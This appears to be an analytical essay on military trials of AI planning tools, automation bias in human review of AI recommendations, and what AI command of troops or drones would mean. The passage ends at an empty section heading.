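The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division tried commercial AI tools across the whole planning procedure during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. It produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each. Three captains from its staff describe the experience for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point.

When the division's order arrived, an AI tool pulled out the tasks, constraints and deadlines, and the brigade sent its battalions a usable warning order within an hour. Another tool drafted the mission analysis for the staff to correct. Later, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation at the map for twenty minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added detail. Software transcribed the discussion, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order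 in the Army's format.

The brigade's executive officer also had an AI tool generate awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early, and took them to the meeting where the staff coordinated the plan. This may be one of the safer ways to use the technology, because a weak question wastes only a minute or so of the staff's time, while a wrong grid reference in an order can kill people.

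The captains say that 23 hours is much faster than most brigades manage at a training centre. They give no figure for those brigades, or for their own staff planning without AI, so the time the tools saved is unknown. The pace left the battalions their two-thirds of the available time.

The errors they listed in AI drafts included incorrect unit designations, inverted phase lines (the map lines commanders use to coordinate movement), and plausible control measures that didn't exist in the original order. Some calculations of time and distance were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. In the bridge attack, a mistake that large could mean the artillery stops firing half an hour before the first battalion arrives. Ohlund's team had reported no such inventions at Nellis, where the tools worked from a small, fixed set of documents.

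The section chiefs at Fort Polk caught the errors, and the captains credit training and discipline. But the staff could list only the errors it found, and it may have missed others. The captains don't say how many errors there were per order, or how much of the saved time was spent checking.

The brigade chose not to use AI to develop courses of action, a task the Air Force tested in September. The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer worked out the options at the map. The captains call this the most important finding of the rotation, and argue that developing options depends on imagination, knowledge of the ground and the commander's sense of acceptable risk. But nobody asked the AI for a course of action, so the rotation can't show that it would have produced a bad one.

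The findings of the two experiments can both be right. At Nellis, options were scored on whether they could work, while the brigade's planners were deciding what should decide the battle, where to concentrate their strength and what the reserve should do. An AI tool could produce options that are nearly always workable and still be poor at choosing between them, or it could be good at both. To find out, the Army would have to let AI and human planners write complete concepts for the same battle, and have experienced commanders judge them without knowing which were written by AI.

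### Fourteen students against two

An experiment at the U.S. Army's Command and General Staff College came closer to a controlled comparison. Fourteen students did mission analysis by the usual methods, with minimal help from AI. Two others built AI agents on Palantir's Vantage platform and produced a second briefing. The experiment's two hypotheses, set out in Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), were that AI could match the quality of a human staff's products and that agents with specialist roles could fill gaps in a staff's expertise.

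One agent read the orders, doctrine and commander's guidance and wrote estimates and lists of tasks and risks. A second worked only on intelligence. A third combined their results into a timeline, a problem statement and a mission statement, and a fourth turned everything into slides. The fourth agent never saw the original scenario documents, so it could not check whether an earlier agent had misread them.

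The human staff took about five hours, although the listed parts of that time, including half an hour of rehearsal, add up to five and a half. The AI team took two hours, including one to set up the agents. The saving in labour, which matters more to an army that wants a smaller staff, may be far greater than the saving in time. If everyone worked throughout, the fourteen people on the human staff used at least 70 person-hours and the two on the AI team used 4.

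The experimenters scored the AI briefing by its similarity to the human one, where 100% meant an exact match. It scored 60% overall and 90% excluding the slides that relied heavily on visuals. The intelligence section scored only 30% because its agent could describe obstacles and enemy positions in words but couldn't draw them on a map. The briefing also lacked risk assessments, an omission the experimenters traced to gaps in their instructions to the agents.

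Similarity to the students' work is an awkward measure of quality. The experimenters thought the AI's mission statement was clearer than the students' version, but their scale, read strictly, counts any improvement as a mismatch. If both teams had overlooked the same minefield, the AI's score would not have dropped. The article doesn't identify the scorers or state whether they knew which team had produced which slides.

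The experimenters considered their first hypothesis partly confirmed. They considered their second confirmed for intelligence, even though that section scored lowest, because the agent's text agreed closely with the human analysis. This agreement supports the narrower claim that AI can supply much of an intelligence officer's written work, but the brigade commander in the bridge attack also needs to see where the mines are.

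The agents ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, so a repeat with current models might well do better, especially on maps. Newer models won't necessarily fix the missing risk assessments, because the agents depended on what two students remembered to write down. Human staff officers are trained to include risk in a mission analysis without being reminded.

The Army has since tried AI with larger groups, including 61 students who acted as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division in a two-week simulation. Small Wars Journal (2026) concludes that AI can make up for a shortage of people in an exercise of that size. This mostly benefits training, since AI could let a staff practise without tying up the headquarters above it.

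### Plans that look right

Unlike the section chiefs at Fort Polk, who distrusted the AI's drafts from the start, a team at the US Army War College trusted an AI for too long. On 18 July 2025, in a war game about the Pacific, the team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had discouraged its use at the beginning because of problems in earlier games. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) recount in *AI Command and Staff* that the players asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed it.

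The plan Donovan gave the team looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this about thirty minutes into play, but one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change course. They don't report how a team without Donovan did, and one incident can't show how often officers defer in this way. Measuring that would take controlled experiments. The incident does show that trained staff officers can miss a basic flaw that makes a plan unworkable when they first read it.

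Wilcox and Metcalf also draw on an earlier trial with the staff of US Army North, where they say language models were unreliable at calculation, at reasoning about physical space, and at remembering material that no longer fitted into their input. The weakness at calculation matches the wrong march times at Fort Polk and may be the easiest to fix, since an agent can use ordinary software for the arithmetic.

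Their other example comes from a crisis exercise on 1 July 2025, in which Army officers training as strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. The students never considered Taiwan, and Donovan didn't mention it. The lead facilitator, who had seen the same gap in other students' proposals since Taiwan faded from the news, noticed the omission.

Wilcox and Metcalf see this as a failure of abductive reasoning, which they define as the ability to draw inferences about situations without precedent. They argue that language models lack this ability by design because they learn from existing text. The example doesn't fit the argument well, because the link between Taiwan and a crisis with China has many precedents, and years of news and policy papers in a model's training data would have included it thousands of times. Donovan seems to have answered only the question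 it was given, without looking for missing factors. The students did the same, though their reasoning had no such limits. An explicit request for missing factors, like the questions that the brigade's executive officer generated at Fort Polk, might have led Donovan to mention Taiwan.

Donovan's first recommendation was also far more aggressive than the students' final proposal. In a real crisis, this might be more dangerous than omitting Taiwan. But a single comparison can't show that the model is generally more aggressive than American officers, or that the students' milder policy was better. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal, and the War College is expanding its use of AI in larger war games to examine the findings further.

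### A Chinese battalion agent

Reports of a Chinese test appeared in April 2026. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) describes an AI agent that supports decisions at battalion level. A team from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the National University of Defense Technology presented it in the journal *Command Control and Simulation*. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that, in simulated amphibious assaults, the agent made decisions 43% faster than experienced commanders and identified relevant information with over 90% accuracy. The Defense Post took these figures from the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper.

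If "43% faster" means 43% less time, the agent would need just under six minutes for a decision that takes a commander ten, a much smaller gain than the Air Force reported. The 90% is a score for finding information. An agent could find nine of ten relevant reports and miss the one showing where the beach is mined. Neither figure measures whether the decisions were right.

CW Pakistan says the PLA has reportedly deployed the system, while The Defense Post describes a test. Either way, the figures come from simulation. Press accounts of Chinese military papers have also been badly wrong before. Jia's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* examined an earlier South China Morning Post story that said PLA researchers had tested a military AI on commercial chatbots. Jia found no military AI in the paper. The researchers had simply typed a question into the chatbots and read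 the answers. That story was about a different paper and proves nothing about the battalion agent, but a claim that an AI outperformed human commanders needs at least a description of the scenarios and a list of the commanders' mistakes.

### Decoys, bad data and war

American testers have mostly worked in favorable conditions. War on the Rocks describes the setting at Nellis as controlled, with carefully prepared data. The captains at Fort Polk say their tools ran on unclassified networks with good connections, and cloud-based models might not work at all where an enemy is jamming communications.

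The Air Force's main measure of quality may not show whether the enemy has deceived an AI tool. Suppose the enemy places five inflatable guns east of a bridge and hides the real ones to the west. Using intelligence that shows only the decoys, the tool writes several plans that send the brigade around the western side. Each plan has enough fuel, the right units and a realistic timetable. A judge who checks the plans against the same intelligence could rate them all viable, even though they all lead the brigade into the real guns.

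Good decoys would fool human planners too, so a useful test would give people, AI tools and mixed teams the same false information and count how often each group noticed the deception. An intelligence sergeant might ask why guns that have been in place for a week have left no tracks. A model with access to every image might detect the missing tracks sooner, or it might have labelled the decoys as guns on the first day and not rechecked that label.

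The tools need a similar test with bad data. The best company at Nellis cleaned its inputs before the experiment, but no headquarters under attack has a software team with time to clean every report. Testers could delete a tenth of the reports, delay another tenth by six hours and put a few digits in the wrong order, then see how quickly the plans get worse. A tool whose score dropped from 97% to 90% would still be very useful, but if it dropped to 50% while its orders read just as smoothly, it would be worse than a slow human staff that knows it is short of information.

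The figures from combat so far cover speed and the number of targets struck, and come mainly from the use of Maven against Iran. They can't show how a different staff would have planned the same operation. Training centres could provide that comparison, because several brigades can fight over the same ground against the same opponents, some with AI and some without. The captains from the 101st describe how their three orders were produced, but not how the battalions performed when they carried them out.

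How well a staff copes with deception and bad data will also depend on the people checking the output. At Fort Polk, the section chiefs kept the invented control measures out of the final orders because they knew the original well enough to spot the additions. A headquarters that buys AI because it lacks such officers is the least likely to notice these errors. War on the Rocks reports that Chinese procurement documents present AI decision aids partly as a way to compensate for weaknesses in the PLA's officer corps.

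## When a human commander only approves what the AI proposes

Nominal command means that a human approves orders without the time, information or freedom to judge them. At Fort Polk, the section chiefs could have initialled the AI's drafts even if they had never read the division's order or had only ten seconds per page. Under nominal command, a brigade still formally has a commander, whose name is on every order, but the orders would be the same whoever held the post.

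Commanders have always relied on work they haven't checked. A colonel attacking a bridge signs an order with a dozen annexes and reads perhaps two of them closely. This is ordinary delegation, because the colonel chose the plan and wrote the intent, and the annexes only detail how to carry them out. The officer who wrote the fuel annex answers for it and can explain it, and after a year together the colonel knows which of that officer's estimates to doubt. A human staff also works slowly enough for the colonel to interrupt while the plan is taking shape. Even without AI, a weak colonel who signs whatever a forceful chief of staff proposes is a commander in name only. AI makes it easier to become one, because a finished plan can arrive in seconds with nobody present who worked it out.

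Command becomes nominal when a headquarters treats an approval as a judgement, although nobody made one. Openly leaving a task to a machine is different. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy tells to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilots monitor the launch and remain responsible, but nobody claims they are steering.

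### Four conditions for real command

Approving an AI's proposal amounts to command when the commander has time to judge it, information that doesn't come from the AI, the competence to find faults in it, and the freedom to refuse it without penalty. These conditions are not official, but if any one is missing, a headquarters could pass off a mere approval as a decision.

A person who approves an AI's proposals must have enough time to change the decision for a reason. Suppose an AI staff officer recommends moving the main attack from the road to the ford. The colonel needs perhaps ten minutes to look at the map, ask the intelligence officer what has changed and think about the battalion already on the road. If the artillery timings lock in thirty seconds, the colonel can only guess. But a sergeant beside an automatic gun may need only two seconds to see that it is tracking a friendly helicopter,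 so no fixed number of seconds works as a test.

A colonel with ten minutes to review the plan may still have no evidence except the system's own map. If the system has labelled seven enemy guns on it, the colonel can check that the plan avoids them but not whether they are really guns. A scout's radio report or the original drone footage would be independent evidence. The Fort Polk staff had independent evidence in their memory of their own discussion, which they could compare with the AI's draft order.

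*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, discusses a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed 168 people. American investigators believed that US forces were responsible, and a preliminary Pentagon review pointed to an intelligence error about the location. American staffs were using Maven to suggest and rank targets, but it was unclear whether Maven had suggested the school, which had probably been on US target lists for years. The mistake may well have been human. According to Gupta, the people who approved the strike failed to notice that the intelligence was out of date. When several people approve a target using the same outdated record, their approvals amount to only one check, whether a person or a program supplied the record.

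Operators lacked competence in the Patriot accidents of 2003. Patriot is a US Army air defence system with two modes. It can fire by itself unless someone stops it, or wait for an operator to confirm each shot. During the invasion of Iraq it was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of them against coalition aircraft, and three people died. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) partly blame the Army's training, which critics said consisted of rote drills, and its preference for the automatic mode. In some of the incidents the system was waiting for confirmation, and an operator confirmed a shot at a wrongly identified aircraft. One researcher they quote describes such operators as "nominally in control".

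Skill at the job isn't always enough. The same report covers the two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, in which 346 people died. The pilots were qualified, but Boeing had added software that could push the nose down and had not explained it well to them. An experienced colonel could be in the same position after an update changes how a planning tool ranks its options.

A commander can lose the freedom to reject the AI's proposals without any change in the rules. Suppose the division receives a weekly table showing how often each brigade rejected the AI's recommendations and how much delay this caused. If colonels were blamed for rejections that turned out badly, while bad approvals were treated as system faults, most would learn to approve. Software can also limit the commander's choices. In the report's comparison of aircraft makers, a Boeing pilot can override the computer's limits, but an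 Airbus pilot can't exceed certain hard ones. A planning tool that lets the colonel choose any of three plans but not reject them all is closer to the Airbus design.

Some people refuse to go along with a machine even at great personal risk. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, decided that a computerised warning of an American missile launch was false and didn't pass it on to his superiors. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who want a human in the loop for nuclear weapons have someone like him in mind. An army can't expect every officer to take that risk, so it has to make refusal safe.

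### How readily people follow a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable, and it can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's combat system, AEGIS, had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending.

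Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

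People who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time when the advice came from an algorithm. The rate was 25% among people with a little more knowledge and experience, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a beginner's overconfidence that fades with experience.

However, changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, while those with perfect scores did so 18% of the time. This fits the competence condition, because people who can do the task themselves rely on the AI less.

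Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages appear to count rounds with right advice in the total. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimate that about 8% of cadets and 18% of the public followed the advice when it was wrong. The cadets also paid more attention to how well the source had been tested, changing 8.5% of their answers when it was well tested and 4.6% when it wasn't, while the public's rate was almost the same in both cases.

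The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44 to 45% of trials. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet from the start, and a cadet who keeps a correct answer after the AI confirms it hasn't rejected the AI's advice. The study's total is 516 trials, which is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, about 524 if 236 cadets each played five easy rounds and received advice in four rounds out of nine.

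The survey also covered cadets, not colonels at war, and matching a tail to a picture is much easier than finding the flaw in a brigade plan. An experiment with serving personnel came closer to real targeting. *Black Box Warfare* tested a replica of an AI targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. It found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion. Whether that is an improvement depends on which recommendations people then accept, since a fluent explanation can also make a wrong target more convincing.

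Research on ordinary AI users is much less reassuring. Gupta reports a study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which people followed an AI assistant about three-quarters of the time when it was wrong. A thirty-second time limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow it rather than override it. If the starting rate were three in four, tripling the odds would raise it to nine in ten.

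These results don't give a single rate of deference for soldiers. People seem to resist a machine more when a mistake could kill civilians or when they can check its answer at a glance, and less when they are hurried and the answer is hard to check. Staff work with language models is often hurried and hard to check. War on the Rocks points out that reviewing a polished recommendation at machine speed is a different mental task from building one. But the evidence on how officers handle such reviews is still mostly anecdotal, such as the Army War College player who defended Donovan's unworkable plan. Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used a language model in several planning exercises, but the War on the Rocks article that draws on them is mainly about how planning teams should change to use such tools, and it doesn't show how often officers would miss a planted error.

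Better tools may not prevent automation bias errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has approved two hundred sound recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

### The dispute over Gaza

The best-known claim that soldiers approved AI-proposed targets without judging them comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system that they said marked people as suspected militants. The investigation drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The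 outlets also reported that the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

The Israeli military rejected this account and said it had no AI system that identified militants or predicted who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that it met the requirements of international law and Israeli directives.

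Kahn and colleagues side partly with the military in a footnote to the West Point study. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they say the early claim that decisions took seconds was "likely incorrect". They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had decided to accept. *Black Box Warfare* gives this some support, since its Israeli participants were reluctant to follow the machine, but participants in an experiment have no superior pressing them to produce more targets quickly.

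A twenty-second review at the last step would be unremarkable if an analyst had already spent an hour on the target. If nobody had, the officer at the screen commanded the strike in name only. Commanders who had set the system's threshold, knowing that about one target in ten would be wrong, would still have judged the overall risk, so real command would have rested with them. That would identify who chose the threshold, but it wouldn't make the threshold lawful or humane. The system's logs could settle much of the dispute by showing how long reviewers spent on each target, which sources they opened and how often they said no. If one target in ten was wrong and reviewers rejected almost none, the officers' account would be hard to deny.

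### Two hundred and forty recommendations

Even a conscientious commander can run out of time to review what an AI proposes. Suppose an AI staff officer sends 240 recommendations in a 12-hour watch, or one every three minutes. If a real review takes ten minutes, a human officer working without a break can review 72 of them, or 30%. Suppose also that 12 of the 240, or 5%, are wrong. If the officer picks at random, the 72 will contain 3.6 of the wrong ones on average. If the officer catches 80% of the errors in the recommendations reviewed, that stops about 2.9. The officer approves the other 168 unread, so about 9 of the 12 wrong recommendations take effect.

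The numbers are invented, but the reviewer's skill isn't the main limit in this example. Even a reviewer with perfect skill would let more than eight errors through. The table shows what happens when the headquarters changes something other than the reviewer's skill.

| Change | Wrong recommendations that take effect | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | |
| Three minutes on each of the 240, catching 20% of errors | 9.6 | The officer looks at everything and stops less |
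| Only 72 recommendations, all reviewed | 0.7 | The headquarters loses about 160 sound ones |
| Four reviewers instead of one | 2.4 | Three more qualified officers per watch |
| Review the 60 gravest first | 9.1 in total, but only 0.6 grave ones instead of 2.3 | Somebody has to sort them correctly |
| A separate check flags half the wrong ones and a tenth of the sound ones | 6.2 | The check needs its own data |
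| The AI is wrong 1% of the time instead of 5% | 1.8 | The officer still reviews only 30% |

Cutting the number of recommendations helps most. A headquarters could ask the system for fewer, or have someone review each one before it takes effect. Either way the headquarters acts more slowly, and some of the 160 sound recommendations it loses might have saved lives.

Triage doesn't change how many errors get through, because the officer reviews the same number of recommendations. It makes the missed errors less harmful, such as a supply truck taking a longer road. The AI shouldn't do the sorting alone, because a grave mistake that it labels as routine would skip the review. The colonel could set the categories in advance, for instance by requiring a person to review every order that commits the reserve or could endanger civilians.

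An independent check must fail in different ways from the system it checks, so a second copy of the same model isn't enough. A simple program that compares coordinates with a list of schools and hospitals would be more useful, provided other people keep the list up to date. In the table, flagged recommendations go to the front of the officer's queue, and false alarms take up nearly four hours of the watch.

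A more accurate AI prevents more mistakes than most of the other changes. With an error rate of 1%, only 2.4 wrong recommendations would take effect even if nobody reviewed anything. An army that cared only about the number of mistakes might reasonably buy the better model and stop using a reviewer. Its orders would improve, but it could no longer say that the reviewer was in command.

### Cheaper prediction and scarcer judgement

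The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI would make human commanders more important. They treat current AI as a technology for prediction, which they define as filling in missing information from data. A decision also needs judgement about which outcomes matter and how much. When one thing becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap petrol makes a car more worth having. An AI tool might predict the hours and casualties for each plan at the bridge, but the colonel still has to weigh time against casualties, and will face such choices more often as predictions improve and multiply.

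Experience in Japan partly supports them. A planner at U.S. Forces Japan, writing in War on the Rocks, says that language models made it much easier to produce and revise coherent campaign plans, but the models couldn't decide which objective should come first when the command couldn't achieve them all. The planner says that plans usually fail at that point, and not for lack of information.

The opposing argument is that speed removes human judgement, however valuable that judgement may be. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) warns that commanders who defer to AI will gradually lose the skill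 of judging. If these warnings are right, judgement could become scarce just as demand for it grows.

The two arguments are compatible. Goldfarb and Lindsay can be right that human judgement is more valuable than ever, even if officers don't have time to exercise all the judgement that the predictions call for. In the twelve-hour watch, 240 predictions called for 40 hours of judgement, and the officer had only 12.

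Commanders can make some judgments in advance. The colonel can decide on Monday how much risk to civilians is acceptable and which losses should halt the attack, and the staff can apply those limits on Tuesday night without waking anyone. A commander's intent already works this way. This approach will fail when something happens that the colonel didn't foresee, such as refugees filling the road to the bridge, and then a person needs time to think again.

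Sometimes a commander has no time to review what the AI proposes, as when a missile is a minute away. In much staff work, though, headquarters itself creates the hurry. Suppose a brigade has sixteen hours to plan an attack and an AI tool produces the plans in eight seconds. The colonel then has nearly all of the sixteen hours to choose between them, unless the division commander responds to the tool's speed by moving the attack earlier.

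## What it would mean for an AI to command

An AI commander is an AI system whose orders bind subordinates without a human adopting each one. If a colonel signs whatever the software proposes, the battalions are still obeying the colonel's order, so the software is not commanding them. Many systems that people call AI commanders don't meet this definition, either because their orders don't bind subordinates or because a human adopts each one.

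An order is binding when the subordinate has a duty to carry it out and risks punishment for refusing. A lorry driver has no such duty to obey his satellite navigator, even if he follows it all day. Similarly, a planning program whose advice a colonel always takes has great influence over the brigade but no authority, because the colonel has no duty to take that advice.

A human adopts an order by making it his or her own before it takes effect. The power to cancel an order later is weaker than adoption. A division commander can countermand any order from a brigade's colonel, but the colonel still commands the brigade. Likewise, a general who could overrule an AI at any moment might still have put it in command.

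Nobody can court-martial a program, so whoever gave the AI its post would presumably have to answer for its actions. "AI commander" therefore means an AI that makes the decisions, whether or not any law would recognise its post.

### One message, three cases

Suppose an AI in the brigade's headquarters sends the message "go to the ford". If the recipients are drones, the AI is directing machines, which have no duties and can't disobey in any legal sense.

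If an AI sends a battalion a message saying where to cross a river, the soldiers' duty to move may still come from their colonel. The colonel may have ordered them to cross at the bridge or the ford, whichever the system reports to be under less fire. The AI's report then determines where they cross, but the AI is directing them within a human's order.

The AI might also choose the ford itself, without anyone having mentioned it. The bridge is down, and the AI has worked out that the division needs a crossing more than it needs this particular bridge. The battalion must go because the army has given the AI authority over the brigade. The AI is a commander only in this case. In the others it is a controller, even if the drones are armed and the battalion loses a hundred soldiers in the water.

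An AI could count as a commander however small its unit. The War on the Rocks essay that argues officers should command agents as subordinates mentions a British officer's suggestion that the army promote a robot to corporal, with humans under it. If those soldiers had to obey the robot as they obey other corporals, including when it made a new plan, it would be an AI commander with perhaps half a dozen subordinates.

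### How an order becomes limits for machines

When an AI directs machines, the human commander mostly sets limits. Suppose the colonel wants twenty armed drones to keep the enemy's reserve away from the crossing until the division is across. A captain would understand that order, but for the drones' software the colonel must specify where and when it may operate, against what, and with how much force. Software agents that defend the brigade's computers need the same four limits in another form.

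| Limit | Twenty armed drones | Agents defending the brigade's network |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A box four kilometres by three, excluding 500 metres around a village | The brigade's own computers, listed by address |
| Time | 04:00 to 07:30, then return | Permissions that lapse at noon unless an officer renews them |
| Target | Armoured vehicles moving west | Computers that show any of a listed set of signs of intrusion |
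| Force | No more than 12 strikes, with small warheads | Disconnect a computer, but never erase it or attack the intruder |

Setting these limits takes judgement. If the drones misidentify their target in one strike out of twenty, 12 strikes will hit an average of 0.6 wrong targets, with a 46% chance of hitting at least one. A cap of six strikes would halve the average but let more of the reserve through. The colonel makes that choice before the drones take off, and it may be the most important decision any human makes about them.

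The limits in the table can fail to capture the colonel's purpose. If the crews of the enemy reserve drive west towards the brigade's lines to surrender, they still match every limit. The drones need a further rule for when to stop, and somebody who can apply it. The colonel also has to decide in advance whether the drones should carry on or return if jamming cuts the link.

The War on the Rocks essay proposes giving agents the intent as well. The US officer who wrote it runs dozens of AI agents as a hobby, on home computers in a Maryland basement. Their mission is to find underpriced AI hardware and buy it before resellers do, and they work around the clock, including when he is unreachable. He thinks commanders should learn an agent's strengths from its record on particular tasks, as they would a soldier's, because the records are so uneven. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos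 Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a much older model had solved.

A language model can do more with an intent than a drone's targeting program can. It might infer from the purpose of the attack that a crew waving a white flag is no longer part of the reserve. But an officer will find it much harder to check afterwards whether an agent interpreted a sentence sensibly than whether it stayed inside a box on the map. The essayist also keeps hard limits on his agents, including restrictions on tools and switches that shut them down, and their mistakes cost him some money. He also holds that an agent can't be answerable as a person in a post is, so the human commander must own all the authority and risk, even when agents serve as subordinates.

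An agent that runs on a company's servers answers to the vendor as well as the unit. The essay therefore argues that units should control the models they use, so that they can probe these models and train them for particular missions.

### A command for autonomous weapons

A human officer, not an AI, will lead the US Autonomous Warfare Command, a planned headquarters for drones and robots. The commander would hold four-star rank, the highest in the American services in peacetime. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026 because the Pentagon's purchasing system couldn't keep up with the pace of war. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives its approved mission as bringing the forces and industry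 together to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. The Pentagon plans to nominate the first commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the headquarters working in a basic form by 1 October.

The command is still a plan. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with its own budget and career fields. Meanwhile, the Army has ordered work on autonomous artillery, supply boats, reconnaissance and equipment for breaching obstacles, for use by fiscal year 2028.

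These plans would put many more machines under human commanders, which could weaken human control. If a brigade has a hundred groups of drones and each group needs limits on area, time, target and force, the colonel in command has 400 limits to set. No colonel will work those out by hand, so an AI staff officer will draft them. If the colonel then approves all 400 at once, the human decision is reduced to approving a machine's proposal.

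### Soldiers under machine direction

Most plans for combining people and machines assume that people will be in charge. The defence analyst Paul Scharre popularised the centaur, which has a human head on an animal's body, as an image for such teams. One of his examples is an American gun that can shoot down rockets by itself, though under current doctrine a person must authorise each engagement. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, predict that in many teams an AI will instead direct a group of people. They compare these teams to the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body.

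Sparrow and Henschke start from the observation that AI has become good at mental work faster than robots have become good at walking through mud, handling shells or clearing a building. On a ship, software may soon be able to choose the route, run the air defences and rank the targets, but people will still have to load the weapons and repair the engines. Officers are therefore easier to replace than sailors. Sparrow and Henschke also argue on moral grounds that, as machines speed up combat, an AI that directs soldiers could keep them from shooting one another and get more of them home alive. If it could, an army would have a duty to consider using it.

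Critics reply that an AI can't make the moral judgements that targeting requires. Sparrow and Henschke answer that the setting often makes these judgements easier. In some stretches of sea, every enemy submarine may be a lawful target, and software can tell a submarine from a fishing boat. The argument is weaker for towns, where robots also perform worst and an army would most need human soldiers.

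Their best evidence comes from civilian work. In Amazon's warehouses, algorithms send instructions to workers' handheld devices on what to fetch and where to find it. The system stores goods wherever retrieval will be quickest, so a worker without the device couldn't find them. Logistics software sets truck drivers' routes, monitors their speed and sometimes penalises them automatically.

The warehouse example shows that people will take detailed direction from a machine for a whole shift, but not that a machine can command. Sparrow and Henschke weaken their case by treating "control, supervision, or command" as a single idea. Managers decide what the warehouse is for, and the handheld device directs workers on the managers' authority. The worker can also resign, which a soldier in the middle of an attack can't do.

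An AI acting within a human's order can still direct troops in great detail. Suppose a captain tells a platoon, "Inside the building, follow the system." Through an earpiece, the AI then tells each soldier which doors to take, when to pause and who goes first. The captain gave the order to enter this arrangement, but the AI makes nearly every decision that might get a soldier killed. If the captain set no limits and can't follow what is happening inside, he commands in name only.

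Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur a model for cognitive evolution across the levels of war* uses "minotaur drift" to describe how people slide into this relationship through automation bias. It would forbid machine-led teams at the strategic level and allow them at lower levels only by deliberate choice. Generals can also slide into this relationship. Another article in War on the Rocks favours letting advanced AI shape command decisions but warns that commanders may end up carrying out brilliant strategies they can't understand.

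The experiments with West Point cadets and with the public don't show whether soldiers would obey a machine under fire. They measured whether participants took advice about aircraft, which they could ignore without penalty. Soldiers train to obey and face punishment if they don't, so they may comply far more often than the cadets did. They may also comply less often, because no cadet had to run across a street under fire on a program's orders. In a better test, squads would move through a training village under orders that came sometimes from a captain and sometimes from a system. A few of the orders would be plainly wrong, and observers would count how many soldiers obeyed, questioned the order or refused.

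### The virtual commander in Shijiazhuang

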